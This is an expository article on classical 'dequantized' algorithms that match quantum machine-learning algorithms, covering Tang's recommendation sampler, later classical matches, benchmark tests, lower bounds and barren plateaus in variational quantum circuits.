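Tang's simplest routine estimates an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For x = (1, 2, 2, 4) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1), the exact answer is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9. The routine draws an index s from the tree for x, looks up the entries xₛ and yₛ, and records 25·yₛ/xₛ, where 25 is the squared length of x.

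| Index drawn | Probability | Value recorded | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/25 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/25 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/25 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16/25 | 6.25 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 9, so the recorded values are correct on average. Each row of the table contributes 25 to the average of their squares, which is 100, so the variance is 100 − 9² = 19. Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N, so 1,900 draws reduce it to 0.01 and give a standard error of 0.1.

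In general, the mean is the inner product x·y and the variance is ‖x‖²‖y‖² − (x·y)². To get the error down to a fraction ε of ‖x‖‖y‖, the program needs about 1/ε² draws, however many entries the vectors have. A few extreme values can distort an average, so Tang computes several averages and takes their median, which makes a large error very unlikely.

Repeating both vectors a million times gives each one four million entries and raises the inner product to 9 million. With 1,900 draws, the standard error is 100,000, which is still about 1.1 percent of the answer. The only extra work is that each draw takes 22 steps down the tree instead of 2.

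Aaronson's earlier classical method for clustering picked positions uniformly at random, so it worked only when the entries had similar sizes. Sampling from the tree picks larger entries more often, which helps because they contribute more to the inner product. If x and y each have a single 1 in the same position and zeros elsewhere, sampling from the tree finds the 1 on every draw, while uniform sampling finds it once in n draws on average.

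This accuracy is relative to the lengths of the vectors, not to the inner product, which matters when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. If y is instead (1, 1, 1, −1), the inner product drops to 1 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 1, but the squared values still average 100, so the variance rises to 99. Getting within 1 percent of the true answer then takes 990,000 draws, compared with about 2,350 for the original y. The number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy is proportional to tan²θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. If they are perpendicular, the answer is zero and no number of draws can guarantee any relative accuracy.

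Quantum computers keep the quadratic speedup from Aaronson's comparison, but gain no more than that even when the entries vary widely in size.

### A small matrix in place of a large one

The first half of Tang's algorithm adapts a method from *Fast Monte-Carlo Algorithms for finding low-rank approximations* (Frieze, Kannan and Vempala, 1998). They wanted to find the strongest patterns in a table too large to analyse in full. In a collection of documents, for example, each row might record how often each word appears in one document, and the patterns would be topics. They pointed out that a program can prepare to sample from any table in one pass, and that for documents it can often choose rows according to file size.

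In a small example of the method, Ana and Ben prefer thrillers, and Chloe and Dev prefer comedies. The singular values of their ratings table are 12 and 8.

Suppose the program draws two users, with probabilities proportional to the squared lengths of their rows, and gets Ana and Chloe. To draw each film, it picks one of these two users at random and then draws from that user's tree. Say it gets Thriller A and Comedy A. It then looks up the two users' ratings of these films, which form a matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 5).

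The program must rescale these ratings to make up for the ones it left out. It divides each rating by q√(pr), where q is the number of rows and columns drawn, p is the probability of drawing that user and r is the probability of drawing that film. Here q is 2 and both probabilities are 1/4, so the divisor is 1/2 and every rating doubles. The new matrix has rows (10, 2) and (2, 10), and its singular values are 12 and 8, the same as those of the full table.

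The same four lookups would work for a table of a million users and a million films, which has a trillion ratings, if half of the users and half of the films belonged to each type. The divisor would change, and the calculated singular values would be 3 million and 2 million, which are again exactly right.

The example assumed a lucky draw. Half the time, the two users drawn have the same taste, and the small matrix misses one of the patterns. If the program draws 20 users and 20 films, the chance of missing a type of user or film falls to about one in 4,000. The types will still rarely come up in equal numbers, which shifts the estimated singular values slightly. Real tables also contain noise, so more accurate results require a larger sample.

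Frieze and colleagues proved that the required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the table. The film patterns in a matrix A depend only on AᵀA, which lists the inner product of every pair of film columns. If S is the matrix of sampled rows, rescaled to have equal lengths, then SᵀS equals AᵀA on average. With about 1/ε² rows, the total difference between the two is typically at most ε times the sum of all the squared ratings. As with inner products, sampling rows according to their squared length prevents a few large rows from ruining the estimate. The same reasoning justifies sampling columns of S to get the small matrix.

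Let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method of Frieze and colleagues finds a rank-k approximation D for which ‖A − D‖² exceeds the smallest possible value by at most ε‖A‖². Its running time is polynomial in k, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Even writing down a single pattern takes a million steps if there are a million films. The method avoids this by describing each pattern as a weighted sum of sampled rows. In the example, the two patterns are

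(Ana + Chloe)/12 = (½, ½, ½, ½) and (Ana − Chloe)/8 = (½, ½, −½, −½).

For each pattern, the program uses the small matrix to compute one weight per sampled user, and it stores only those weights, however many films there are. To find a film's entry in a pattern, it looks up each sampled user's rating of that film, multiplies it by that user's weight, and adds the results.

### From a few users to one recommendation

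Tang's complete algorithm takes a table stored in trees, a user who wants a recommendation, and a threshold σ for the singular values.

1. Draw q users, with probabilities proportional to the squared lengths of their rows.
2. Draw q products, each time picking one of these users at random and drawing from that user's tree.
3. Look up the q² ratings where they meet, rescale them, and compute the small matrix's singular values and vectors by a standard method. Discard those with singular values below σ.
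4. Describe each remaining pattern as a weighted sum of the sampled users' rows.
5. Estimate the inner product of the visiting user's row with each sampled row.
6. Use these estimates to work out how much of each pattern the visiting user's row contains. This gives one weight per sampled user.
7. Draw a product from the resulting weighted sum of rows.

The first four steps don't depend on who is visiting, so the platform can reuse their results for many recommendations.

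The user's row in the low-rank approximation is AᵢSᵀMS, where Aᵢ is the user's original row, S holds the sampled rows, and M is a q-by-q matrix from the third step. Multiplying Aᵢ by Sᵀ gives the q inner products, multiplying by M turns them into q weights, and multiplying by S turns the weights into a row with one entry per product. The program never carries out that last multiplication in full.

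Suppose a new user, Eli, has rated Thriller A 4 and Comedy A 2 and hasn't seen the other two films. His row is (4, 0, 2, 0), and the sampled users are again Ana and Chloe. We can ignore Eli's own small effect on the patterns. The inner product of his row with Ana's is 22, and with Chloe's it is 14. His row therefore contains (22 + 14)/12 = 3 units of the first pattern and (22 − 14)/8 = 1 unit of the second. Writing the patterns in terms of Ana's and Chloe's rows gives ⅜ of Ana's row plus ⅛ of Chloe's, which is (2, 2, 1, 1).

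The algorithm has filled in the zeros in Eli's ratings using the ratings of users with similar tastes, so Thriller B, which he hasn't seen, now has a score of 2. The scores are lower than his real ratings because the program counted unseen films as zeros. Kerenidis and Prakash's model corrects for this by dividing every known rating by the fraction of ratings that the platform knows, but the correction doesn't affect which films are more likely to come up. A draw from (2, 2, 1, 1) returns each thriller with probability 40 percent and each comedy with probability 10 percent.

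With a million films, the program can't write out this row to draw from it. It has trees for Ana's and Chloe's rows but none for their weighted sum. The seventh step therefore uses rejection sampling, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. The program picks one of the sampled users, with probability proportional to the squared length of that user's weighted row, and draws a product from that user's tree. It then looks up this product's rating for every sampled user, multiplies each rating by the user's weight, and accepts the product with probability

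(sum of the weighted ratings)² / (q × sum of their squares).

This fraction never exceeds 1. If the program rejects the product, it starts again.

In the example, the program picks Ana 90 percent of the time and Chloe 10 percent of the time, so about 87 percent of its candidates are thrillers, when the correct share is 80 percent. It corrects this by accepting only 57 percent of the thrillers and 94 percent of the comedies, so that exactly 80 percent of the accepted films are thrillers. It needs about 1.6 attempts on average to accept a film.

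The number of attempts depends on how much the weighted rows cancel, not on how many products there are. If the program sampled from Ana's row minus Ben's, which is all zeros, it would reject every candidate. Tang proves that her algorithm avoids harmful levels of cancellation by discarding the weak patterns that would need large weights.

Cancellation also gives quantum computers a real advantage. Tang told Quanta Magazine that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel each other out, but that the quantum recommendation algorithm doesn't depend heavily on this. Her classical program handles minus signs by ordinary arithmetic, adding up q weighted ratings at a single position. This works when q is small. But in a Fourier transform, every output entry combines all n input entries, so the same arithmetic takes n steps for each candidate. For the closely related Hadamard transform, Tang notes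 that a classical algorithm needs about n lookups to sample from the output, even with sample and query access to the input.

### Tang's theorem

Tang's main theorem is about a classical algorithm that takes a matrix A stored in trees, a row i, a singular value threshold σ and two error parameters, ε and η. The algorithm draws the index of a product from row i of a matrix D that is close to a low-rank approximation of A. For any set of products, the probability that the draw falls in the set is within ε of the probability under an exact draw from that row.

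The approximation keeps every pattern with a singular value above (1 + η)σ and drops every pattern below (1 − η)σ. Patterns between these limits may survive in part. The algorithm never measures singular values exactly, so it can't guarantee a sharp cutoff. D differs from this approximation by at most ε‖A‖ in total size.

The number of steps is a product of powers of four quantities, multiplied by a factor of log(mn) that comes from the trees. Two of the quantities are 1/ε and 1/η. The third, ‖A‖/σ, limits how many patterns the algorithm has to keep. The squares of the singular values add up to ‖A‖², so at most ‖A‖²/σ² patterns can have singular values of at least σ. In the film example, ‖A‖² is 12² + 8² = 208. With a threshold of 8, at most three patterns can qualify, and two do.

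The low-rank condition is that this ratio stays small as the table grows. If each of n users likes one product that nobody else likes, the table has n singular values, all equal to 1. For a threshold of 1, ‖A‖²/σ² is then n, and the running time grows as a power of n. Good recommendations would be impossible in this case anyway, because nobody's ratings help predict anybody else's. The quantum algorithm also needs low rank, because its running time grows as a power of the number of patterns.

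The last quantity, ‖Aᵢ‖/‖Dᵢ‖, is the length of the user's original row divided by the length of the part that the strong patterns explain. For Eli, the squared lengths are 20 and 10, so the ratio is about 1.4. For a user whose tastes fit none of the patterns, it could be very large. Under the assumptions of the recommendation model, Tang shows that the ratio stays below a constant for a constant fraction of users, so the fast running time doesn't cover everyone.

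A second theorem shows that the recommendations are as good as the quantum algorithm's, up to constant factors. It uses Kerenidis and Prakash's assumptions about users and ratings, including that the known ratings are a uniformly random sample of all ratings. Some assumption like this is needed because a platform with data on only half of its products couldn't sensibly recommend the other half.

Tang's algorithm slows down more than the quantum one as the allowed error ε shrinks. Its running time grows as a power of 1/ε, while the quantum algorithm's grows only with log(1/ε). This could matter for a task that needs extremely precise sampling, but it matters little for recommendations, because the table is only approximately low-rank and the platform knows only some of the ratings. Once ε is smaller than the errors these cause, reducing it further barely improves the recommendations.

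The theorem describes how the running time grows, and the exponents in its bound are so large that it doesn't show the algorithm to be fast in practice. But it settled Aaronson's question. For low-rank tables, the number of steps grows with log(mn) on a classical computer too, so no one could have proved that it must grow as a power of mn.

### An unequal comparison

Tang's paper is consistent with Kerenidis and Prakash's analysis of their own algorithm. The classical methods they used as a baseline were slower for two reasons unrelated to quantum computing.

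| | Storage | Output | Growth of running time with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classical systems | Ratings in an ordinary list | Approximation of the whole table | Power of mn in advance, then proportional to n for each user |
| Kerenidis and Prakash | Trees | One product | Power of log(mn) |
| Tang | Trees | One product | Power of log(mn) |

Kerenidis and Prakash considered whether the trees would help a classical computer, and wrote that the running time of classical matrix reconstruction "does not change given the new data structure". That is reasonable, since a program that fills in an m-by-n table has to write mn numbers however the input is stored. But their own algorithm draws one product instead of reconstructing the table. A fair comparison would be with a classical computer that also had the trees and had to draw one product, and their paper gives no lower bound on how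 long that would take.

Phase estimation was also a poor guide to whether the quantum speedup was real, because a routine that is essential to one speedup may be replaceable in another. Aaronson had taken its presence as evidence that the speedup was real, since Shor's algorithm relies on it. In the recommendation algorithm, phase estimation only has to separate a few strong patterns from many weak ones. Tang describes her version of Frieze and colleagues' sampling method as essentially a dequantized form of this step.

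Tang concluded from this that a classical algorithm should get sample and query access to the same data whenever it is compared with a quantum learning algorithm that assumes fast state preparation. Tang argues that an exponential speedup should come from the algorithm itself rather than from fast state preparation.

Ordinary data doesn't come with sample and query access, so assuming it may seem to favor the classical side. Setting it up for an arbitrary vector with n entries takes about n steps, while a quantum computer with superposed access to the entries can prepare the corresponding state in about √n. But both are far more than the logarithmic running times at issue, so an exponential speedup requires data in some special form. The usual forms, such as trees, vectors with few non-zero entries and vectors with entries of similar size, all make classical sampling fast as well. Tang also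 points out that classical sampling works on existing computers, while state preparation needs a quantum computer. Her rule is an argument from these cases and doesn't prove that every future way of preparing states will allow fast sampling.

Aaronson called the result "both a defeat and a victory" for research on quantum algorithms. It removed the field's best example of an exponential speedup for a practical learning problem. But Tang's algorithm was also exponentially faster than any previous classical algorithm for the problem, and she found it by studying a quantum one. When she presented the proof at Berkeley, listeners soon suggested other quantum algorithms that the same techniques might work on.

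## 2018 to 2025: how far the classical matches reached

By November 2018, four months after posting the recommendation algorithm, Tang had matched two more quantum algorithms on a classical computer.

The clustering algorithm of Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost estimates how far a new point lies from the average of a group. Aaronson's classical algorithm for this task worked only when all entries had similar sizes. Tang removed this restriction by writing the squared distance as an inner product of two very long vectors. A program can sample from one of them using the trees that hold the data, so the routine from her first paper can estimate the inner product. Let Z be the squared length of the new point plus the average squared length of the points in the group. To get within ε of the squared distance, the quantum algorithm takes about Z/ε steps and Tang's takes about Z²/ε². For Z = 2 and ε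 = 0.01, the quantum algorithm takes about 200 steps and the classical one about 40,000, and neither figure depends on how many points there are.

The other was principal component analysis. Tang's low-rank method already found approximate patterns. A recommendation uses only their combined effect, but principal component analysis has to return each pattern separately. If two patterns are almost equally strong, a small error can blend them, so Tang assumed a gap between successive singular values, which measure the patterns' strengths. The quantum algorithm needs the same gap because it tells patterns apart by strength. Her bound on the classical running time was much worse this time. It contains the 12th power of ‖A‖²/σ², which limits the number of patterns, while the quantum running time is proportional to ‖A‖²/σ² itself.

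Linear equations came next. If b is the right-hand side and A has the patterns σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the solution is the sum of the vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by (uᵢ·b)/σᵢ. When there are only a few patterns, a program can find them from a small sample of A, estimate each uᵢ·b by more sampling, and then sample from the solution by rejection sampling. Two teams worked this out independently in November 2018 and later merged their papers as Chia, Gilyén and colleagues (2020). Seth Lloyd, the L in HHL, was a coauthor. The method needs A to have low rank, so it doesn't match HHL, which handles sparse matrices of any rank.

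### One method for many tasks

These quantum algorithms all break a matrix into patterns, each weighted by a singular value σ, and replace σ with a function f(σ). A recommendation algorithm keeps σ if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. An algorithm for solving linear equations replaces σ with 1/σ. Researchers had recently combined nearly all known quantum algorithms for linear algebra into one framework of this kind, the quantum singular value transformation.

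In 2019 two groups independently built a classical counterpart to quantum singular value transformation. *Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Singular Value Transformation* (Jethwani, Le Gall and Singh, 2019) covered a large class of smooth functions. The functions have to be smooth because the sampled singular values are slightly wrong, and a steep function would magnify the errors. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Chia, Gilyén and colleagues, 2019) also showed how to add and multiply matrices.

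Chia and colleagues traced all of the earlier results to the fact that the row sampling Frieze and colleagues used to approximate AᵀA also works for a product AᵀB of two different matrices. Sampling s rows with probability proportional to their squared lengths in A typically gives an error of at most ‖A‖‖B‖/√s. With 10,000 rows, that is 1 percent of ‖A‖‖B‖, whether the matrices have a million rows or a trillion. The result is a weighted sum built from the sampled rows, and a program can sample from that sum too, so it can use the sum as the input to the next operation.

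They used this framework to recover the earlier matches and add new ones, including one for simulating low-rank quantum systems. They also completed the match for Rebentrost and colleagues' support vector machine. Ding, Bao and Huang had already argued that a classical algorithm could do the same job, but hadn't given explicit bounds on its error or running time.

### Why low rank matters

If a matrix A is scaled so that its largest singular value is 1, then ‖A‖², the sum of the squared singular values, is at most 10 when the matrix has ten patterns. It is a million when the matrix has a million patterns of equal strength. The number of rows that the classical framework samples grows in proportion to ‖A‖². A program can skip nearly all the rows of a matrix with ten patterns because most of them repeat information found in other rows, but when a million rows hold a million independent patterns,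 skipping any row loses information.

The running time of a quantum computer that loads its data from trees also grows with ‖A‖ because, as Chia and colleagues explain, the trees let it apply A/‖A‖ rather than A. But if A is sparse and the computer can quickly calculate the position and value of each non-zero entry, it can apply A/s instead, where s is the sparsity. For a trillion equations with ten non-zero entries in each row, s is 10, while ‖A‖, which the classical sampling method can't avoid, could be about a million.

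Classical algorithms probably cannot match the quantum algorithms for sparse linear systems, because such systems can encode any quantum computation. Tang's doctoral thesis divides quantum machine learning into algorithms for sparse data and algorithms that load data from a memory, which implicitly need the data to have low rank. If any quantum algorithm gives an exponential speedup, the sparse-data algorithms must too. Classical algorithms can match the memory-based ones with at most a polynomial slowdown.

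The classical methods do not extend to Fourier sampling, for a related reason. The n singular values of a Fourier transform matrix are all equal, so no small set of patterns describes it. Tang's rejection sampling would need about n attempts to draw one sample, and each attempt would add up n numbers. For a million entries, that comes to about a trillion steps, while the fast Fourier transform computes the entire output in about 20 million.

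### A bound of 10²⁴ steps

The classical results need the same scrutiny as the quantum ones. Tang's proved bound for recommendations is about k¹²/ε¹² steps, where k is the rank and ε is the error. For a rank of 10 and an error of 0.1, that is 10²⁴ steps, or about 30 million years at a billion steps per second. Kerenidis and Prakash imagined a platform with 100 million users and a million products, where the standard method would take about 10²⁰ steps to find every pattern in the table. The bound for Tang's exponentially faster algorithm is 10,000 times larger.

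Better analysis lowered the bound. The algorithm by Chia and colleagues takes about ‖A‖⁶σ₁¹⁰/(σ¹⁶ε⁶) steps, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and σ is the threshold. In the same example, this is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁴ steps, or between one second and 28 hours, depending on how far the strongest pattern exceeds the threshold. Other tasks remained impractical. For semidefinite programs, a family of optimization problems, an earlier classical match had a bound containing 1/ε⁹². Chia and colleagues halved the exponent to 46, which still means at least 10⁴⁶ steps for an error of 0.1.

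All these figures are upper bounds on running time. An algorithm may finish much sooner than its bound, and the only way to find out is to run it.

### Tests on random matrices, stocks and films

In *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019), Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues programmed the classical algorithms for recommendations and linear equations and timed each step. The team worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company, and included Lloyd. They compared the algorithms with a direct calculation, which finds all the patterns in the full matrix and then computes the answer exactly.

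Their three main tests used a random matrix, the prices of 474 stocks that stayed in the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2018, and 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens database. The stock problem was to divide money among the stocks to minimize risk for a given expected return, which reduces to a system of linear equations. In the table, the error is the median relative error of the entries in the solution.

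| | Random matrix | S&P 500 | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40,000 × 20,000 | 475 × 475 | 611 × 9,724 |
| Rank | 5 | 475 | 611 |
| Condition number | 5 | about 22,300 | 181 |
| Patterns used | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Rows and columns sampled | 4,250 and 4,250 | 340 and 340 | 450 and 4,500 |
| Error | 9% | 74% | 71% |
| Time, sampling algorithm | 2,470 s | 114 s | 156 s |
| Time, direct calculation | 5,193 s | 0.15 s | 2.0 s |

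The sampling algorithm outperformed the direct calculation only on the random matrix, which the researchers had built to have low rank and a low condition number. On both real datasets it was much slower and gave poor answers. When the researchers made the random matrices less favourable, errors grew quickly, and the typical error reached 100 percent at a condition number of 100.

On the random matrix, the step of finding the patterns took 84 seconds by sampling and 5,191 seconds directly. This step comes from Frieze, Kannan and Vempala's 1998 method. Tang's additions, which estimate the weight of each pattern and draw from the result, took about 900 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the equivalent direct calculation. Preparing to sample took up the rest of the sampling algorithm's time. On MovieLens, estimating the weights took 124 of the 156 seconds, and the direct calculation needed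 less than a thousandth of a second. Tang's steps avoid work that grows in proportion to n, but that work is trivial when n is in the thousands. Arrazola and colleagues concluded that at practical sizes it is better to find the patterns by sampling and do the rest directly.

To test the algorithm at the sizes it is meant for, they also used a formula to define a matrix with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) rows and columns. No computer could store this matrix, but a program can calculate any entry on request. With three patterns and a condition number of 3, the algorithm ran for 4.3 hours and the entries of its solution were off by 41 percent on average. With ten patterns and a condition number of 10, it ran for 29 hours and the average error was 414 percent.

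Arrazola and colleagues took this as evidence that the algorithms run faster than their proved bounds suggest. For linear equations, the bound at the time was κ¹⁶k⁶‖A‖⁶/ε⁶, where κ is the condition number. With k and κ both at 10, and even with ‖A‖ and ε set to 1, the bound is 10²² operations, far more than a computer can do in 29 hours. But that run had an error of 414 percent, so it is weak evidence that the algorithm can solve the problem in fewer steps. The random matrix is a better example, because the same formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ operations for an error of 9 percent, and the program finished in 41 minutes.

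They also argued that practical datasets tend to be sparse and high-rank, which suits quantum computers because quantum running times don't depend on rank. This is true of HHL, but not of quantum algorithms that load their data from trees, such as the recommendation algorithm, which slow down as ‖A‖ grows, just as the classical algorithms do. A dataset like MovieLens, with hundreds of patterns, is therefore harder for these quantum algorithms as well as for the classical ones.

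### An older method in disguise

The code was in Python and the team hadn't tried to make it fast, so a better implementation might have performed well. In *Quantum-Inspired Algorithms from Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, Chepurko, Clarkson and colleagues (2020) provided a better implementation and a simpler explanation of why the algorithms work.

Statisticians and computer scientists had long used random samples to speed up calculations with large matrices. A standard technique is to choose rows by their leverage scores, which measure how much each row contributes to the matrix's patterns regardless of its length. Suppose three users have the row (5, 5, 0, 0) and a fourth has (0, 0, 1, 1). The first three share one pattern, so each has a leverage score of 1/3. The fourth is the only one with the second pattern, so it has a score of 1. Sampling by leverage picks the fourth user half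 the time, while sampling by squared length picks this user about 1.3 percent of the time (2 in 152).

Squared lengths can still replace leverage scores if the sample is large enough. A row's squared length is between σₖ² and σ₁² times its leverage score, where σₖ is the smallest non-zero singular value. Taking κ² times as many samples, or 75 times as many in the example, therefore makes up for the difference. The bounds for the quantum-inspired algorithms already required more samples as κ grew, so Chepurko and colleagues concluded that these algorithms were doing leverage score sampling "in disguise".

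This let them use theorems from the older field. For ridge regression, which fits linear equations while penalizing large solutions, they replaced a bound containing κ¹⁶/ε⁶ with one containing κ³/ε⁴. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new bound assumes a penalty about as large as σ₁², and a large penalty makes the problem easier. For recommendations, they also improved the accuracy guarantee. The error of Tang's approximation can exceed the smallest possible error by ε‖A‖, while the error of theirs is at most about 1 + ε times the smallest possible.

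They then repeated the MovieLens test on a laptop, using ten patterns. Their algorithm took 0.18 seconds, an improved version of Arrazola and colleagues' code took 0.97 seconds, and an exact calculation took 2.5 seconds. Their algorithm's approximation was 4.2 percent worse than the best possible, and the improved code's was 2.6 percent worse. On a larger table of word counts from blogs, the three methods took 0.45, 1.8 and 37 seconds.

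The sampling methods do better here partly because the test is different. Chepurko and colleagues timed only the low-rank approximation and left out the weight estimation that had taken up most of the earlier MovieLens run. They also measured error over the whole table instead of in individual entries.

Their results for ridge regression were mixed. On an artificial matrix with 7,000 rows and 9,000 columns, their algorithm took 0.67 seconds and the exact solution took 24 seconds. But on a dataset of 515,345 songs with 90 attributes each, the algorithm took 0.245 seconds with an error of 4.5 percent, while the exact solution took 0.251 seconds. About three quarters of the algorithm's time went into preparing to sample. If a platform already maintains the trees, this preparation is unnecessary and the algorithm is about four times as fast.

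Chepurko and colleagues didn't compare their program with the standard sampling methods in their own field, arguing that none offers the same combination of features. Their tests therefore show an improvement over earlier quantum-inspired code and, in some cases, over exact calculation, but they don't show that anyone with an ordinary regression problem should switch to their program.

### The minus sign

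Researchers on the quantum side objected that the comparison was now unfair to quantum algorithms. Tang gave classical algorithms sample and query access wherever quantum algorithms received copies of a quantum state. *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (Cotler, Huang and McClean, 2021) proved that this access can be exponentially more useful than the copies.

Their simplest example has two vectors with d = 2ⁿ entries. In one vector, every entry is 1/√d. The other is the same except that its first entry is −1/√d. The task is to find out which vector has the minus sign. A classical algorithm with query access only needs to look up the first entry of one vector.

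A quantum algorithm that receives only copies of the corresponding n-qubit states has to measure them, because it can't look anything up. The two states are almost identical, with an inner product of 1 − 2/d, or about 0.999998 for 20 qubits. Each copy provides so little information that the number of copies needed grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, whatever measurements the algorithm makes. Getting the right answer 90 percent of the time takes about 130,000 copies of each state for 20 qubits and about 140 billion for 40 qubits.

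Quantum computers can run any classical algorithm, so a classical computer wins this contest only because it has more information about the vectors. Cotler and colleagues gave a second example in which the vectors are far apart, which shows that the classical advantage isn't limited to vectors that are nearly the same. One vector is a random list of real numbers and the others are random lists of complex numbers. A classical algorithm can find the real vector by reading one entry of each and checking for an imaginary part, but a quantum algorithm needs at least about 2ⁿᐟ² copies.

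They also considered states that a quantum computer can prepare with a short program. Exact query access to the entries of such states would let a classical computer solve counting problems that researchers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. No one could build a device that provides this access in general.

Cotler and colleagues therefore proposed that a classical algorithm should receive only what a quantum computer could efficiently extract from copies of the state, such as a record of measurement results. Under this rule, some exponential speedups return. Huang, Cotler, McClean and others had proved that quantum principal component analysis is exponentially better than any classical method that works from measurement results. This is consistent with Tang's result because her algorithm starts with access that measurements can't provide.

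Whether sample and query access is a fair comparison depends on where the data come from. Cotler and colleagues concede that it is reasonable if someone prepares the states from a list of numbers in an ordinary memory. Film ratings, stock prices and word counts are data of this kind. Setting up the access then takes less effort than preparing the states, and the quantum algorithms that Tang and others matched "do not yield an exponential speedup" in this setting. The objection applies when the states come directly from a physical system, such as a quantum sensor, and nobody has a list of their amplitudes. Chia and colleagues had made the same exception in a footnote, writing that a classical computer has little hope of doing efficient linear algebra on quantum data.

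Later work took both points into account. *Quantum Deep Learning*, a review of the field by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), treats the form of data access as part of the problem that an algorithm is said to solve.

### What remained between the two sides

For low-rank data in a classical memory, the remaining quantum advantage is polynomial. *Lower bounds for quantum-inspired classical algorithms via communication complexity* (Mande and Shao, 2024) proved that classical algorithms with sample and query access can't remove this advantage entirely.

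Their proof turns an algorithm into a conversation. Suppose Alice holds the top half of a matrix, Bob holds the bottom half, and a coordinator wants to run a sampling algorithm on the whole matrix. Alice and Bob first report the total squared length of the rows they hold. Whenever the algorithm needs a random row, the coordinator picks Alice or Bob with probability proportional to these totals and asks that person to draw one. To look up an entry, the coordinator asks whoever holds it. Each request takes only about as many bits as writing down a position and a number, so a fast algorithm would give a short conversation.

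But some questions are known to require long conversations. If Alice and Bob each have a list of n yes-or-no answers, they need to exchange about n bits to find out whether both lists have a "yes" in the same position. Mande and Shao constructed regression problems whose solutions settle this question, so any sampling algorithm needs many requests to solve them. They used similar arguments for other tasks. The table shows how the required resources grow with ‖A‖, leaving out other factors.

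| Task | Best quantum algorithm | Best classical algorithm | Classical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | ‖A‖ | ‖A‖⁴ | ‖A‖² |
| Recommendations | ‖A‖ | ‖A‖⁴ | ‖A‖² |
| Principal component analysis | ‖A‖ | ‖A‖⁶ | ‖A‖² |
| Clustering | ‖A‖² | ‖A‖⁴ | ‖A‖⁴ |

If a matrix has 100 patterns of strength 1, ‖A‖ is 10. For recommendations, the quantum algorithm's complexity then includes a factor of 10, the best known classical algorithm's includes a factor of 10,000, and no classical algorithm of this type can get that factor below about 100. For problems other than clustering, there is still room for better classical algorithms or stronger lower bounds.

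In theory, quantum algorithms also slow down much less than the classical matches as the permitted error shrinks. Chia and colleagues consider this difference artificial, because it disappears when a user has to extract a number from the final quantum state by repeated measurement.

Exponential gaps remain outside low-rank data. For Fourier sampling, Mande and Shao cite a theorem about two people who each hold a list of N plus and minus signs. To sample from a type of Fourier transform of the two lists' product, they must exchange about N bits. This implies that a classical algorithm with sample and query access needs at least about N/log N requests, so no improvement to Tang's method will match the quantum computer on this task.

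There is no such proof for sparse, full-rank linear systems. The evidence is that a fast classical algorithm for solving them would also let classical computers simulate quantum ones quickly. HHL keeps its exponential speedup on these systems if the condition number is small enough, but according to Chia and colleagues, typical datasets don't meet that requirement.

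## 2021 to 2026: quantum learning claims based on benchmarks, and claims based on proofs

HHL and the quantum recommendation algorithm came with proofs, but they need large, error-corrected quantum computers that nobody has built. Many researchers turned to variational quantum models, which are small enough to run on existing quantum machines or to simulate on ordinary computers. Few of these models have a proven speedup on practical problems, so their inventors usually promote them with benchmark scores.

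### Circuits trained like neural networks

A variational model is a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters, usually rotation angles. Some rotations encode a data point, and the parameters set the angles of the others. The circuit is run and measured many times, and the average result is the model's prediction. A classical computer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on training examples, as it would for a neural network.

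The smallest example has one qubit. The program rotates it by the input x and then by the parameter θ. Each measurement gives 1 or −1, with an average of cos(x + θ), and the model predicts one class if the average is positive and the other if it is negative. Training requires the slope of this average with respect to θ. To find it, the program runs the circuit with θ raised by 90 degrees and again with θ lowered by 90 degrees, then halves the difference between the two averages. With 10,000 parameters, a single training step takes 20,000 such circuits, and the program must run each one many times to estimate its average.

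In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) compared 12 popular quantum models with ordinary classifiers, such as a support vector machine and a simple neural network, on 160 datasets they built from six kinds of two-class problem. Overall, the ordinary classifiers did better. The researchers worked at Xanadu, the company behind the earlier tests of Tang's algorithm, and simulated the quantum circuits on classical computers. They tuned the quantum models and ordinary classifiers in the same way, trying a grid of settings for each model and dataset and choosing among them by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

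They also performed an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. They removed entanglement, which links the qubits so that a full description can need 2ⁿ numbers for n qubits. Without it, a classical computer can track each qubit separately, so the circuit can't have an exponential advantage. The models without entanglement often scored as well as the originals or better, so the scores on these datasets usually didn't depend on the feature that makes quantum circuits hard to simulate.

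All of these problems were small enough to simulate, so the study doesn't rule out an advantage at larger sizes. But most of the favourable scores for variational models also come from small problems, and larger circuits are harder to train.

### Slopes that vanish

Suppose a circuit has n qubits, each rotated by its own angle, and the program multiplies the n measurement results together. The average product is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. If the angles start at random, the slope with respect to any one angle has mean zero and variance 1/2ⁿ. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 0.00000003. An average over N runs has an error of about 1/√N, so finding out whether to raise or lower a single angle takes about 10¹⁵ runs, or more than 30 years at a million runs per second.

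Researchers call this a barren plateau. The problem depends partly on what the program measures. If it averages the n results instead of multiplying them, the variance of the slope is 1/(2n²), and with 50 qubits a few thousand runs are enough. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (Kerenidis, 2026) describes a more general theory. The gates in a circuit generate a family of possible operations, and for suitable measurements the variance of the slope is about 1 divided by the family's dimension. The slope therefore vanishes in circuits that can perform almost any operation, but circuits confined to a small family can be trained.

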